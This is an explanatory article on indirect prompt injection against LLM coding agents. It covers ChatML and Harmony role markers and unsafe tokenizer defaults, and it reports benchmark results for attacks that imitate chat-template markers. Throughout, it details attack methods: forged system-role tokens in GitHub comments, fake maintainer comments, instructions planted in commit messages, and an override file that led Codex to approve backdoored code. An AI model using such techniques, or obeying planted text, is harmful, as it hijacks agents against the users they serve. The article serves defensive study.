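# Separating and authenticating what an LLM agent reads: role delimiters, context separation and signed data

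## What an agent reads and how an attacker can alter it

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that continues text. An LLM agent is a program that uses an LLM to do a task: the model writes out the next action, ordinary software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model as more text. People use agents to sort email, book travel and repair code. To do this work, an agent must read a lot of text that its user didn't write, such as web pages, messages from strangers and the output of other programs. Anyone who can write to one of those sources can try to steer the agent. This attack is called indirect prompt injection. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), a survey of how attackers build such text, cites a scan of 1.2 billion web addresses that found more than 12,000 injections, and a count by Google in which malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February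 2026.

One family of defences tries to track who wrote each piece of text an agent reads. Some mark each piece with its source, and others train the model to treat text according to those marks. Cryptographic signatures can prove who wrote a text, and tracking systems follow data from its source to the actions it influences. Each stops only some kinds of tampering.

### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works. The agent software, also called the harness, sends the standing instructions and the user's request to a server that runs the model. The server turns the text into tokens, which are whole numbers that each point to an entry in the model's vocabulary. The model then produces new tokens that form either a final answer or a tool call, which is a request for the agent software to do something, such as run a command.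 After a tool call, the software carries out the request, appends the call and its output to the model's previous input, and sends everything again. The loop ends when the model writes a message to the user instead of another call.

Everything the model receives for one such step is its context. In Codex the old context is an exact prefix of the new one, which lets the server reuse earlier computation. A comment that the agent fetched at its third step is therefore still in the context at its thirtieth, unless the context grew so long that the software replaced it with a condensed version. Codex also keeps its requests stateless, so it resends the history each time, and the model treats whatever history it receives as the record of what happened.

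The context is a structured list until it reaches the server. Each message has a role, a label meant to show whose text it is. The roles are system, developer, user and assistant, in decreasing order of priority. Tool calls and tool results are separate items with their own types. The server then flattens the list into one token sequence, with marks such as those of ChatML, an early OpenAI format, to show where each message begins and ends. The user role can also cover text that the user never typed, such as the message Codex itself writes to tell the model which folder it is working in.

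### A request to fix a bug

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, work with an example that is useful well beyond their own paper. GitHub is a site where software projects keep their code. An issue is a discussion thread there about one problem, and a maintainer is a person responsible for the project. A software developer runs into an error, finds a public issue about it, and tells her coding agent to apply the fix that the maintainer recommends in the thread. Anyone with an account can comment. (She is the user here. As a role, "developer" means whoever built the agent.)

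After the agent has fetched the issue, the model's context looks roughly like this, if the agent follows Codex's order:

| Part of the context, in order | Who wrote the words |
|---|---|
| System message | The company that runs the model |
| Descriptions of the tools, including one that reads GitHub issues | The agent's maker, and the makers of any tools the user has added |
| General instructions for a coding agent | The agent's maker |
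| Rules on file access, current folder | The agent software |
| The request to apply the maintainer's fix | The user |
| A tool call to read the issue | The model |
| Tool result: author name and role of each comment | GitHub |
| Tool result: body of each comment | Anyone with an account |

The last two rows simplify the tool's actual output. The tool returns one comment after another, each with its author, role and body, so text that GitHub generates alternates every few words with text that a stranger typed. Choi and colleagues call the author and role fields trusted data because the service fills them in by its own logic, and they call the comment bodies untrusted data because outsiders can write anything in them.

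Companies that build models rank these sources by authority. In the ranking that Damianakis and Psounis compile from vendors' documents, the provider's system prompt has full authority, the agent builder's prompt has high authority, and the user's message has medium authority. Tool results and text that a user quotes in her message have none. If the developer pastes the thread into her request, a stranger's words reach the model wrongly labeled with the user role.

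The ranking also fits the task poorly, because the developer has asked the agent to carry out an instruction in a comment, and comments belong to the tier with no authority. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, Nvidia, several universities and security firms, argues that agents often should follow instructions they meet along the way but lack a deterministic way to decide when that is safe. An agent that ignored every instruction in external data would be secure here but would fail the task. The decision therefore depends on the author field. When Choi and colleagues tested three widely used coding agents, Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, they generally refused a command from an ordinary commenter.

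### Four kinds of tampering

The simplest attack is instruction injection. The attacker posts a comment telling the agent to do something else, such as send the developer's passwords to an outside server, and the model treats the comment as an instruction. The attacker needs only a free GitHub account. They control the body of the comment but cannot change the system prompt, the developer's request, the agent software or the name that GitHub prints above the comment. Instruction injection overrides another person's instructions, unlike a jailbreak, which attacks the model's safety training to get content the model would otherwise refuse.

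In agent data injection, the attacker also posts a comment and has the same limited access. The comment imitates the format in which the tool returns comments, so the model mistakes part of it for a separate comment by the maintainer. The comment doesn't tell the agent to abandon its task. The agent does what the developer asked, but uses the attacker's command in place of the maintainer's. The attacker has to know the format, which isn't hard to learn when GitHub's own tools for reading issues are open source. GitHub still records the correct author, and only the model attributes the text to the maintainer.

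In the attacks described so far, GitHub and the tools return records unaltered, as Choi and colleagues assume. Without that assumption, an attacker can change a record after its author wrote it. The attacker could edit a cached copy of the maintainer's comment, control a tool between GitHub and the agent that rewrites the reply in transit, or break into the developer's machine and alter the history that the agent software resends. Each of these requires access that no commenter has, but it lets the attacker rewrite anything that passes through that point, including the author field and, in the history, the developer's own request. The attacker still cannot sign the new version with someone else's key.

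Agents that keep notes from one session to the next give this attacker more to alter. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, warns that corrupt information in an agent's memory can keep shaping its actions long after the source has gone. But often the agent writes the corrupt information into memory itself, after reading planted text. In an attack on ChatGPT's macOS app described in *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, planted text in a document or website caused the app to store malicious instructions in its long-term memory, and the app then sent the user's later conversations to the attacker's server. A check for later changes to the memory would have missed this, because nobody altered it after the app had written it. The attack is an instruction injection with lasting effects, and it needs a different defence.

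Finally, an attacker who cannot alter anyone else's words can still lie in their own. They might comment that an older release of a library fixes the error, when that release has a known security hole. The comment is not disguised and does not address the agent, and its author field is accurate. The developer in the example is protected because she asked only for the maintainer's fix. She would lose that protection if she asked for whatever the thread recommends. And if the maintainer is mistaken or has lost control of the account, her request directs the agent to a bad fix.

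Choi and colleagues write the difference between the two injection attacks as a pair of approximations. Let *I* be the instructions, *T* the trusted data, *U* the untrusted data and *A* the text that the attacker adds, with a plus sign for "containing". The model's output is then LLM(*I*, (*T*, *U*)) when there is no attack, and a successful attack looks like this:

Instruction injection: LLM(*I*, (*T*, *U* + *A*)) ≈ LLM(*I* + *A*, (*T*, *U*))

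Agent data injection: LLM(*I*, (*T*, *U* + *A*)) ≈ LLM(*I*, (*T* + *A*, *U*))

The left-hand sides are the same. The attacker has added text to the untrusted data, and the model behaves as if the text were somewhere else. The notation can easily be extended to other attacks. When someone alters the maintainer's comment in transit, the model receives LLM(*I*, (*T*, *U*′)), where *U*′ is the changed body, and may read it correctly. When the attacker adds an open lie to the untrusted data, the input is still LLM(*I*, (*T*, *U* + *A*)), and the model doesn't misread that either. A model that never confused one part of its context with another would still act on the altered comment and the lie.

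### The comparison with SQL injection

Programmers have met a similar problem with SQL, the language programs use to query databases. A careless web program might build a query by pasting whatever a visitor typed as a name between two quotation marks. A visitor who types a quotation mark followed by some SQL closes the name early, and the database runs the rest as a command. Parameterised queries prevent this. The program first sends the query with a placeholder for the name, and the database parses the query's structure. The database then takes in the name as a value. Because the structure is already fixed, nothing in the name can become a command.

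*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) compares this with related older and newer faults, such as buffer overflows, where an attacker's data spills into the memory that controls a program. Structural barriers dealt with these faults, and better recognition of malicious queries was never the solution to SQL injection.

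In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published in December 2025, David C argues that it is dangerous to expect prompt injection to have the same kind of fix as SQL injection. His example is a recruiter's system that asks a model to score CVs, one of which contains a hidden instruction to approve the candidate. A database engine performs instructions and stores or uses data, but a language model predicts the next token from the tokens so far, with no step that establishes that the CV is only data. He thinks there is a good chance that prompt injection will never be properly mitigated the way parameterised queries mitigate SQL injection.

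He prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". In security, a confused deputy is a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them. He advises using ordinary code to restrict what the system can do, and he likes a rule from an online discussion that a model processing text from some party should have only that party's privileges. In the GitHub thread, the agent would lose its ability to run commands as soon as it read a stranger's comment, which is safe but also prevents it from doing the developer's task.

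The structural part of his argument looks right, and the 2026 papers agree with it. Choi and colleagues add another difference from SQL injection, which works only if the attacker uses exactly the right character, because a parser is strict. A model can take a near miss for a real boundary, even a quotation mark that the software has escaped (marked as ordinary text) to make it harmless. Still, the lack of a parser does not determine how often a given model acts on planted text. Narisetty and colleagues conclude only that defences inside the model can offer no guarantee, not that they always fail.

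Another, less discussed limit of the comparison is that parameterised queries only keep data from turning into commands. They do not check who supplied the data or whether it is true. An exact equivalent for language models would end instruction injection, but it would not stop agent data injection unless it also separated trusted from untrusted fields inside the data. Even then, it would not protect against an altered record or a lie.

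### Hashes, authentication codes and signatures

Cryptography has long had tools for detecting altered records. One is the hash function, which turns a text of any length into a fixed-length value that serves as its fingerprint. According to *Cryptographic hash function*, an entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), it must be infeasible to find a text that has a hash chosen in advance, or two texts with the same hash. Comparing the maintainer's comment with its original hash would therefore reveal a changed word. But computing a hash requires no secret, so an attacker who can replace the comment can also replace a hash stored next to it.

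One party computes a message authentication code (MAC) from the text and a secret key, and another party with the same key can check it. NIST's *message authentication code (MAC)* notes that a MAC exposes both accidental and deliberate changes but does not provide non-repudiation. Because both parties hold the key, an outsider cannot tell which of them produced the code. A MAC suits agent software that checks its own saved history.

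A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The author signs with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, which cannot be used to sign. *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)*, the US federal standard by Chen, Moody and colleagues, lists three uses for signatures: detecting unauthorised changes, authenticating the signer, and proving to a third party who signed. With documents, as with a maintainer's comment, ordinary software can check the signature before the model reads the text, so persuasive wording cannot affect the result. However, a false statement will still pass the check if it has a valid signature.

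### How researchers measure a defence

Two common measures are the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts in which the attacker achieves their goal, and utility, which is the share of ordinary tasks the agent still completes with the defence in place. Neither means much alone. For example, an agent that refuses to read anything has an attack success rate of zero, but it also fails every task that requires reading.

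Much of the evidence comes from *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a set of simulated workplaces built at ETH Zurich and the security company Invariant Labs. It covers office work, Slack, travel and banking. The first version had 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals. Pairing each user task with each attacker goal from the same workplace gives 629 security cases. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) puts the current number of combinations at over 900. The planted text sits where an outsider could put it, such as the body of an email. After each run, ordinary code inspects the simulated workplace to check whether the money moved or the email went out. Debenedetti and colleagues did not use a language model as the judge because a good injection might hijack the judge too.

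AgentDojo reports utility both with and without an attack. In mid-2024, the models it tested solved less than 66% of the tasks without an attack. Attacks succeeded against the best agents in less than 25% of cases, and adding an attack detector reduced this to 8%. More capable models were easier to attack, because a weak model that falls for the planted text often fails at the attacker's task as well. A low attack success rate can therefore reflect a model's inability to complete the attacker's task as much as its resistance to the attack.

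AgentDojo's standard attacks plant instructions, so a good score on them is evidence of resistance to instruction injection only. Choi and colleagues had to extend the benchmark to test agent data injection, which succeeded up to 50% of the time against defences that had kept instruction injection below 1%. AgentDojo also has no GitHub environment. AgentDyn, a newer benchmark that *StepGuard* (2026) uses alongside it, includes GitHub tasks and helpful third-party instructions that the agent should follow, so it is closer to the developer's request.

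The choice of attack matters at least as much as the choice of tasks. Many studies replay a fixed list of attacks, some of them older than the defence under test. In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows the defence and tailors the attack to it. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked 12 published defences this way and got past most of them more than 90% of the time, although most had shown attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations.

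An attacker can comment on a public GitHub issue as often as GitHub allows, and repeated attempts make success more likely. Narisetty and colleagues cite tests on Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model since superseded, in which adaptive attacks on coding agents succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, at least one of a hundred would succeed about 99% of the time, so some of the test scenarios must have been much harder to attack than others.

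## ChatML and later role formats

### From typed labels to ChatML

A language model pretrained only on web text continues whatever text it receives. Yeung (2026), in *Inside the Prompt*, a post for the security company HiddenLayer, gives the example of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which received "Hello!" and predicted the text that would follow. Early chatbot developers got such models to converse by formatting the input as a script. Their software put "User:" before the person's words and "Assistant:" on the next line, and the model filled in the reply. These labels were ordinary text, so a person who typed a line break and "Assistant:" into their message gave the model the same characters that the software would have written.

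In March 2023 OpenAI introduced Chat Markup Language (ChatML), which replaced typed labels with special tokens, vocabulary entries reserved for structure. Each message consists of the token im_start, the name of a role (system, user or assistant), a line break, the text and the token im_end.

OpenAI later took down the document that described the format. hanchung.lee, a developer on OpenAI's forum, noticed that the file was missing from the company's Python repository after version 1.0, and Logan Kilpatrick, then at OpenAI, replied that there were no current plans to republish it. The quotations here therefore come from a copy posted on GitHub that December, *openai's chat markup language* (edwardzjl, 2023).

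OpenAI wrote in the document that ChatML shows the model the source of each piece of text, which gives an opportunity to "mitigate and eventually solve injections". It also wrote that the format, when written as one raw string, "inherently allows injections from user input containing special-token syntax", much as SQL does. The claims are compatible because they concern different ways of writing the same conversation. In the list form, which OpenAI preferred, each marker is a separate object and each text is a plain string, so a marker typed by a user stays part of the text. In the raw form, the markers and the user's words are characters in the same string, and whatever reads it next must work out which are which.

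The first claim also depends on training, because a model may be able to tell that a text came from the developer and still give it too little weight. ChatML marked the developer's instructions clearly at launch, but OpenAI acknowledged later in the same document that its models gave much more attention to examples in user messages, because it had so far trained them on only a few system messages.

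ChatML had no role for text from outside sources, so developers had to put web pages and search results into a system or user message. Microsoft's *Chat Markup Language ChatML (Preview)*, a guide for its cloud customers, suggested the system message. A GitHub thread placed there would have had the same role as the application's own rules.

### From a list of messages to token numbers

In the bug-fix example, the agent software stores the context as a list of messages, each with a role and content. The chat template defines how to turn this list into one sequence. It specifies which marker goes before each message, where the role name goes, and which marker closes the message. The template usually ends by opening a new assistant message, so the model's continuation becomes the reply.

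The tokenizer supplies the numbers. Microsoft works through a tiny case for GPT-3.5 Turbo, in which a user says hello and the template opens the assistant's reply:

| Piece of the sequence | Token number | Kind of entry |
|---|---|---|
| im_start marker | 100264 | Reserved |
| "user" | 882 | Ordinary |
| Line break | 198 | Ordinary |
| "Hello" | 9906 | Ordinary |
| im_end marker | 100265 | Reserved |
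| im_start marker | 100264 | Reserved |
| "assistant" | 78191 | Ordinary |

The role names are encoded as ordinary text. "User" marks the start of a user's message only because the reserved token 100264 comes before it. An attacker who could get that token into a comment could choose any role by typing its name.

Suppose a commenter on the GitHub issue tries this. They type the characters of the im_start marker, the word "system", the characters of a separator marker called im_sep, and then a command. GitHub stores the comment like any other. Yeung ran the marker part of such a text through the tokenizer of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, in two ways:

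| What the commenter typed | Parsed as special tokens (unsafe) | Split into ordinary tokens (safe) |
|---|---|---|
| Characters of the im_start marker | 200264 | 27, 91, 321, 10949, 91, 29 |
| "system" | 17360 | 17360 |
| Characters of the im_sep marker | 200266 | 27, 91, 321, 145582, 91, 29 |

With unsafe encoding, the comment yields the same three numbers that the template writes at the start of a real system message. The model receives only numbers, not the original characters, so nothing else in its input distinguishes the two. With safe encoding, the comment yields thirteen numbers, which represent a few brackets, bars and word fragments around the word "system". Those thirteen tokens decode to exactly what the commenter typed.

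The difference comes from when the software adds the markers. In the safe procedure, which Yeung describes as two steps, the software first tokenizes the content of each message as plain text, then joins the messages and inserts the markers by token ID. In the unsafe procedure, the software first writes the whole conversation, including the markers, as one string. The tokenizer then searches that string for markers and finds both the template's and the commenter's.

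### Unsafe defaults

Many programmers used the unsafe procedure without knowing it. In August 2024 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy warned, in *SQL injection-like attack on LLMs with special tokens*, that common tokenizer libraries parse special tokens out of input strings by default. As an example, he used Hugging Face's widely used library and the tokenizer of Meta's open model Llama 3 to encode a short text containing the characters of the end-of-text marker. The tokenizer replaced those characters with the real end-of-text token, number 128001, and added a beginning-of-text token at the front, which he hadn't asked for.

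Karpathy recommended turning off add_special_tokens, so that the library doesn't add tokens on its own, and turning on split_special_tokens, so that it breaks up marker characters like any other text. He said programmers should then add the real markers in separate code. For OpenAI's tokenizer library, tiktoken, he advised always using the function encode_ordinary. He thought the issue was subtle and badly documented, and guessed that around 50% of existing code had related bugs as a result.

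In *SQL injection-like attack on LLMs with special tokens*, the programmer Simon Willison (2024) tested the split_special_tokens setting on Phi-3, a small open model from Microsoft. By default, the tokenizer converted the text of Phi-3's assistant marker into a single reserved token, number 32001. With the setting on, it converted the same text into six ordinary tokens. Hugging Face added the setting in August 2023 but left it off by default.

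The split_special_tokens option was still False by default in May 2026, according to Hugging Face's *Tokenizer* reference documentation, so the tokenizer does not split a marker that appears in the text. Hugging Face has presumably been slow to change the default because doing so would break existing programs that write markers as text.

The library also has a function, apply_chat_template, that takes a list of messages and formats them. Both Karpathy and Willison suggested it, but Willison added that he would like confirmation that it handles planted markers correctly. His caution is reasonable. Hugging Face describes a chat template as a string that formats a list of messages, and if the output is also a string, the problem remains, because the tokenizer will either parse both the template's markers and the commenter's or split them all. The software has to keep the content separate from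 the markers until after tokenization. A programmer can check this by planting a marker in a test message and looking at the resulting token numbers.

Another approach is to remove marker characters before they reach the tokenizer. Microsoft advised developers to prevent end users from including special tokens in their input, although the sample code in the same guide pastes each message between two markers with no such check. Unlike splitting, removal deletes text that the agent may need. If the GitHub issue is about a bug in someone's chat template, the marker characters are part of the bug report, and an agent that doesn't receive them may be unable to fix the bug.

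### What a correct encoder guarantees

The encoder is correct if it never produces a reserved token number from any outside text. Only the chat template then adds reserved tokens, and it adds them by number.

Safe encoding guarantees that an ordinary program reading the finished sequence could recover exactly the messages the agent software assembled, whatever the commenters typed. To that extent it is like a parameterised SQL query. But the guarantee covers only what the model receives. It does not ensure that the model gives a reserved token the weight its designers intended, or gives no weight to thirteen ordinary tokens that resemble one.

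The guarantee also covers only text that passes through the encoder, and a model can produce reserved tokens itself. *Little Bobby endoftext* (2023) describes how the security researcher Nicholas Carlini found this by accident while GPT-4 was writing code for him. GPT-4 ignored an end-of-text marker in his input. But when he asked it to remove the spaces from a spaced-out version, it wrote the marker itself, dropped his question about a tokenizer and began to discuss obesity. Carlini guessed that the chat software stopped the reply at an end-of-conversation token but not at the older end-of-document token, so the model went on to start a random new document. He reported the bug to OpenAI, which was not worried that anyone would exploit it. An agent often copies and transforms text that strangers wrote, so its software needs to handle reserved tokens in the model's output as carefully as in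 its input.

An encoder also cannot correct a wrong label, such as the user role on a thread that the developer has pasted into her request. The reserved tokens mark only where messages begin and end. Within a tool result, ordinary punctuation and field names separate one comment from the next. Agent data injection imitates these separators, so a correct encoder does not prevent it.

### Harmony and the order of roles

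Later formats added roles for text that had no role of its own in ChatML. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2024), the company's first public rules for model behaviour, listed five roles: platform for OpenAI's own messages, developer for the application's (formerly called system), user, assistant and tool. The application sets the role of each message, and the model never generates it. When instructions conflict, platform messages take priority, followed by developer, user and tool messages. By default, the model should treat any instruction in a tool output or quoted text as information. The user role was still a mixed category, since OpenAI defined it as end users' input "or a catch-all for data we want to provide to the model".

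OpenAI's Harmony, the format for its open-weight gpt-oss models, encodes a version of this scheme in tokens. Its roles, from highest to lowest priority, are system, developer, user, assistant and tool. The developer message holds what most people call the system prompt, while the system message holds settings such as the date and the amount of reasoning.

Each Harmony message begins with a start token (number 200006) and a header. A message token (200008) separates the header from the content, and an end token (200007) closes the message. The header names the role and can also name a channel. The model writes its reasoning in the analysis channel, most tool calls in the commentary channel and its answer to the user in the final channel. To call a tool, the model ends its message with a call token (200012). The agent software runs the tool and adds a message whose header gives the tool's name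 instead of a role, followed by the output.

In the bug-fix example, the header would name the tool that reads GitHub issues, and the content would be the entire thread. This is clearly better than placing the thread in a system message, because there is a reserved boundary before and after the outside text, and the header identifies the program it came from. But the maintainer's comment and the stranger's share the same message and header, and both have the lowest rank.

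In the Phi-3 template that Willison shows, each role has its own reserved token, so token 32001 alone marks the start of the assistant's turn. Many other open models still use ChatML. *ChatML vs Harmony*, a Hugging Face community post, describes the usual form, which keeps the three original roles and adds XML-style tags for reasoning and tool calls. A program that serves several models must therefore use the right template for each, and a string that is a reserved token for one model can be plain text for another.

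OpenAI's current order of authority, which the *Model Spec* (2025) calls the "chain of command", keeps the main features of the 2024 draft. *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that each policy and instruction has an authority level. Hard rules are at the root or system level, and neither developers nor users can override them. Developer instructions come next, followed by user instructions. Some of OpenAI's own defaults rank below user instructions, so if a user asks for a roast, the model should generally deliver one despite a policy against abuse. Tool results have no authority of their own, as in the ranking that Damianakis and Psounis compiled. OpenAI updated the Model Spec on 18 August 2026, and the summary in its *Model Release Notes* mentions no change to the order.

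These levels describe how OpenAI wants its models to behave. Developers teach models the order of the levels by training them on examples of conflicting instructions, and role tokens mark which level applies to each piece of text. An attacker who can imitate the tokens can therefore try to make the model treat their text as if it came from a higher level.

### Imitation markers in tool results

Chang, Jun and Lee (2026), in *ChatInject*, tested how well this works by wrapping standard planted instructions in the markers of the target model's own chat template. The planted text closes the tool result, then adds a false system message demanding that the model obey what follows and a false user message containing the attacker's instruction. It ends by opening an assistant message, as a real template would. The attacker controls only the content of the tool result and knows neither the user's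 request nor the agent's prompts.

The main experiments tested six models with public templates on AgentDojo's Slack, travel and banking tasks and on InjecAgent, another benchmark of planted instructions to cause harm or steal data. On AgentDojo, the average attack success rate was 5.18% with plain text and 32.05% with imitation markers. The corresponding rates on InjecAgent were 15.13% and 45.90%.

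A second version of the attack adds persuasion. Normally an attacker who plants text in a web page gets one attempt and cannot argue with the model. Chang and colleagues planted a whole false conversation of seven turns instead, which GPT-4.1 had written. In it a "user" explains why the extra action is needed, breaks it into harmless-looking steps and gets an "assistant" to agree. They ran this multi-turn version both with plain typed labels and with the model's own markers. The attack success rates on AgentDojo, in percent, were:

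| Model | Single instruction, plain text | Single instruction, markers | Conversation, plain text | Conversation, markers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 17.5 | 54.8 | 60.9 | 80.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.3 | 51.4 | 3.6 | 55.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.0 | 17.2 | 1.8 | 11.1 |
| GLM-4.5 | 0.3 | 20.3 | 17.5 | 48.1 |
| Kimi K2 | 5.9 | 29.3 | 12.3 | 13.9 |
| Grok-2 | 6.1 | 19.3 | 23.7 | 24.7 |

Plain-text instructions almost never succeeded against gpt-oss, the model with Harmony's explicit ranking, in which tool results come last. With imitation markers, the same kind of instruction succeeded about half the time. The effect of the persuasive conversation varied by model. It accounts for most of the attack's success on Qwen3, even with typed labels, but on Llama 4 and Kimi K2 the conversation with markers succeeded less often than a single instruction with markers. Across both benchmarks, markers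 raised the conversation's average success rate from 13.8% to 45.6%.

The attack also usually disrupted the user's task. Kimi K2 completed 71.5% of AgentDojo tasks under the plain-text attack and 35.0% under the single instruction with markers. Imitating the markers that some models use for reasoning and tool calls helped the attacker further in most cases. A fake tool-call block raised the attack success rate on GLM-4.5 from 20.3% to 36.0%, but lowered it slightly on gpt-oss.

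The main comparison doesn't show how much of this a correct encoder would prevent, because it doesn't separate planted markers that became reserved tokens from those that the tokenizer split. But Chang and colleagues also attacked each model with other models' markers, most of which are ordinary text to the target. On Qwen3, the markers of gpt-oss raised the AgentDojo rate from 17.5% to 36.0%, about half the gain from Qwen3's own markers. So ordinary text that looks like a role marker can be enough to strengthen an attack. On GLM-4.5, however, no other model's template got beyond 3.3%, compared with 20.3% for GLM-4.5's own. On InjecAgent, other models' markers often made the attack weaker than plain text.

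Safe encoding may therefore matter a lot for some models and much less for others. The numbers for GLM-4.5 don't prove that it would be safe behind a correct encoder, because its own markers, even when split, would still resemble the real ones more closely than another model's markers do. A direct test would plant the same native markers twice and change only the encoding.

Closed models seem to have the same weakness. The templates of GPT-4o, Grok-3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are secret, so Chang and colleagues borrowed templates from open models. With gpt-oss's Harmony markers, the attack success rate on GPT-4o in AgentDojo rose from 6.4% to 40.1%. Yeung's token listing shows that GPT-4o uses ChatML-style markers, so the Harmony markers probably reached it as ordinary text. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best borrowed template raised the AgentDojo rate only from 8.2% to 10.3%, but the model was more vulnerable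 on InjecAgent. An attacker who doesn't know which model an agent uses can string several models' markers together, which worked better than plain text on all three models tested. The nine models date from 2024 and 2025, and the rates for newer ones may be quite different.

Yeung reports similar behaviour outside benchmarks. When HiddenLayer's researchers put end-of-sequence and beginning-of-sequence markers from Google's open model Gemma into an email, Gemini for Workspace followed the email's instructions about what to show the user. He adds that even invented markers can work if they look enough like the start of a system prompt. They may have less effect than real special tokens, he says, but they still give an instruction more authority than plain text would.

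This also limits what filters can do. A filter that deletes exact copies of known markers misses altered ones. When Chang and colleagues randomly changed 10% of the characters in the templates, the attacks still succeeded more often than plain-text ones on all three models they tested. Attack detectors did lower the success rates, and they caught the false conversation more often with markers than without. But once a detector flagged anything, the software discarded the whole tool result. A stranger could therefore keep an agent from reading a maintainer's fix on a GitHub issue by posting a comment that contains a marker.

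## How agent software places and marks external text

Before any tokenizer runs, the agent software decides which text goes into the system message and which goes into a tool result. The model can't check that decision, and if the software puts text in the wrong message, a correct encoder won't fix the error.

### Sources, roles and scopes

A coding agent loads a lot of text besides the user's request and the tool results. Memory files, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, hold notes and project rules. Skills are short instruction files for particular tasks. Many agents also load settings, folder listings and recent project history. In *What's in Your Agent's Context?*, Li, Cui and colleagues (2026) traced these sources in 12 agents, including Codex, Claude Code and Gemini CLI.

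They describe each source as a triple:

*S* = (*s*, *ρ*, *σ*)

Here *s* is the content, *ρ* is its role in the context, and *σ* is its scope, meaning where and for how long the software keeps loading it. Session scope ends when the agent closes. A source with project scope loads whenever the agent starts in that project's folder, and one with user scope loads in every project on the machine.

An attacker controls some source *S*₁. They gain privilege if their text, or something close to it, turns up in another source *S*₂ with a higher role or a wider scope:

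Message-role escalation: *s*₂ ≃ *s*₁ and *ρ*₁ < *ρ*₂

Cross-scope escalation: *s*₂ ≃ *s*₁ and *σ*₁ < *σ*₂

In the bug-fix example, a comment on the GitHub issue enters as a tool result and lasts for one session. If the agent copies it into the project's AGENTS.md, the comment returns in every later session in that project, with the user role in Codex and Claude Code and the system role in Cline, OpenCode, OpenClaw and several others. A single copy therefore causes both kinds of escalation. The developer probably doesn't know which role her agent gives the file, because vendors often don't document it.

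### Text that the software promotes by itself

Some escalations don't require an error by the model. When Claude Code starts in a folder whose changes are tracked with Git, it puts the five latest commit messages into the system message. Li and colleagues describe a maintainer who uses Claude Code to review a pull request, a change proposed by an outsider. The code is harmless, but one commit message ends with planted instructions that GitHub's default view cuts off. The instructions keep the system role until the session ends, even if the maintainer rejects the change.

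Gemini CLI and Qwen Code list the names of the project's files and folders in a user-role message, so whoever names a file in a downloaded package can insert text into that message.

The attack on Codex exploits the fact that Codex normally loads AGENTS.md but loads AGENTS.override.md instead if the folder contains both. In the test, Codex reviewed pull requests automatically, and the workflow merged those Codex approved. An outsider submitted code with a hidden way to run commands on the server, and an override file that told Codex not to inspect the folder containing that code. Codex found no vulnerability and approved the change. According to Li and colleagues, Codex reports the flaw when the same code arrives without the override file. Loading the rules from the project's main branch, instead of from the change under review, would have prevented this particular attack.

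### Text that the agent copies upwards

Other escalations work only if the model follows the planted text and writes an instruction into a memory file, a skill or a settings file. The software later loads that file with a higher role or a wider scope.

Li and colleagues built a tool called CORA to measure how often this works. An LLM agent reads the source code of the agent under test and lists possible context sources. The list could contain mistakes, so CORA checks it by planting a random string in each source and intercepting the request to the model. The string's position in the request shows the source's real role. CORA also launches the agent under test twice in the same folder and once in another to determine each source's scope. CORA listed 463 sources and confirmed 282.

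CORA next paired each source with every source that had a higher role or a wider scope, which gave 1,761 possible paths. It tested each path in two runs. In the first run, the lower source held an instruction to copy some text into the higher one. CORA then deleted the original instruction and started the agent again with an unrelated task, such as summarising the project. A path counted as working if the agent loaded the copied instruction and carried it out. The results with GPT-5.5 were:

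| Agent | Confirmed sources | Sources with the system role | Possible paths | Working paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aider | 16 | 9 | 62 | 24 (39%) |
| Claude Code | 15 | 11 | 51 | 38 (75%) |
| Cline | 22 | 9 | 103 | 80 (78%) |
| Codex | 20 | 12 | 127 | 80 (63%) |
| Gemini CLI | 27 | 17 | 102 | 65 (64%) |
| Goose | 29 | 23 | 244 | 173 (71%) |
| Hermes Agent | 24 | 15 | 171 | 90 (53%) |
| Kimi CLI | 17 | 11 | 74 | 34 (46%) |
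| OpenClaw | 41 | 33 | 468 | 222 (47%) |
| OpenCode | 25 | 9 | 246 | 148 (60%) |
| Pi-mono | 26 | 21 | 58 | 38 (66%) |
| Qwen Code | 20 | 13 | 55 | 42 (76%) |
| All | 282 | 183 | 1,761 | 1,034 (59%) |

Almost two thirds of the confirmed sources have the system role, and only 30 of the 282 have the tool role. Training a model to trust the system message most will help less if the software puts file names and project notes in that message. Paths also still worked with the vendors' own models. In Claude Code, 61% of them worked with Claude Opus 4.6 and 78% with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

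These percentages come from tests in which the copied instruction asked for something harmless, such as running a "hello world" script, so they are not attack success rates in the usual sense. A model might refuse a harmful request in the same place. But CORA used one simple template, and Li and colleagues regard its count as a lower bound because a person could write better instructions. They also didn't measure how often the agents would obey the same text in its original role, so the experiment can't show how much the higher role increases obedience.

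A sandbox, which limits the files an agent can change, doesn't necessarily stop the copying. In one attack, a security expert checks the obvious memory files in a repository and then runs Gemini CLI inside a sandbox. Gemini CLI also searches subfolders and finds a memory file that the attacker hid several levels down. In that file, the attacker tells the model to save an instruction with the built-in memory tool. The tool can write to the user's global memory outside the sandbox, so Gemini CLI also loads the instruction in every later project the expert works on.

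OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged the findings, and Codex, Gemini CLI and Cline have released versions meant to reduce the risk. Li and colleagues also want vendors to publish a manifest of every source their agent loads, with its role and scope. Developers could then find out that a commit message can reach the system prompt, though the manifest wouldn't block an attack.

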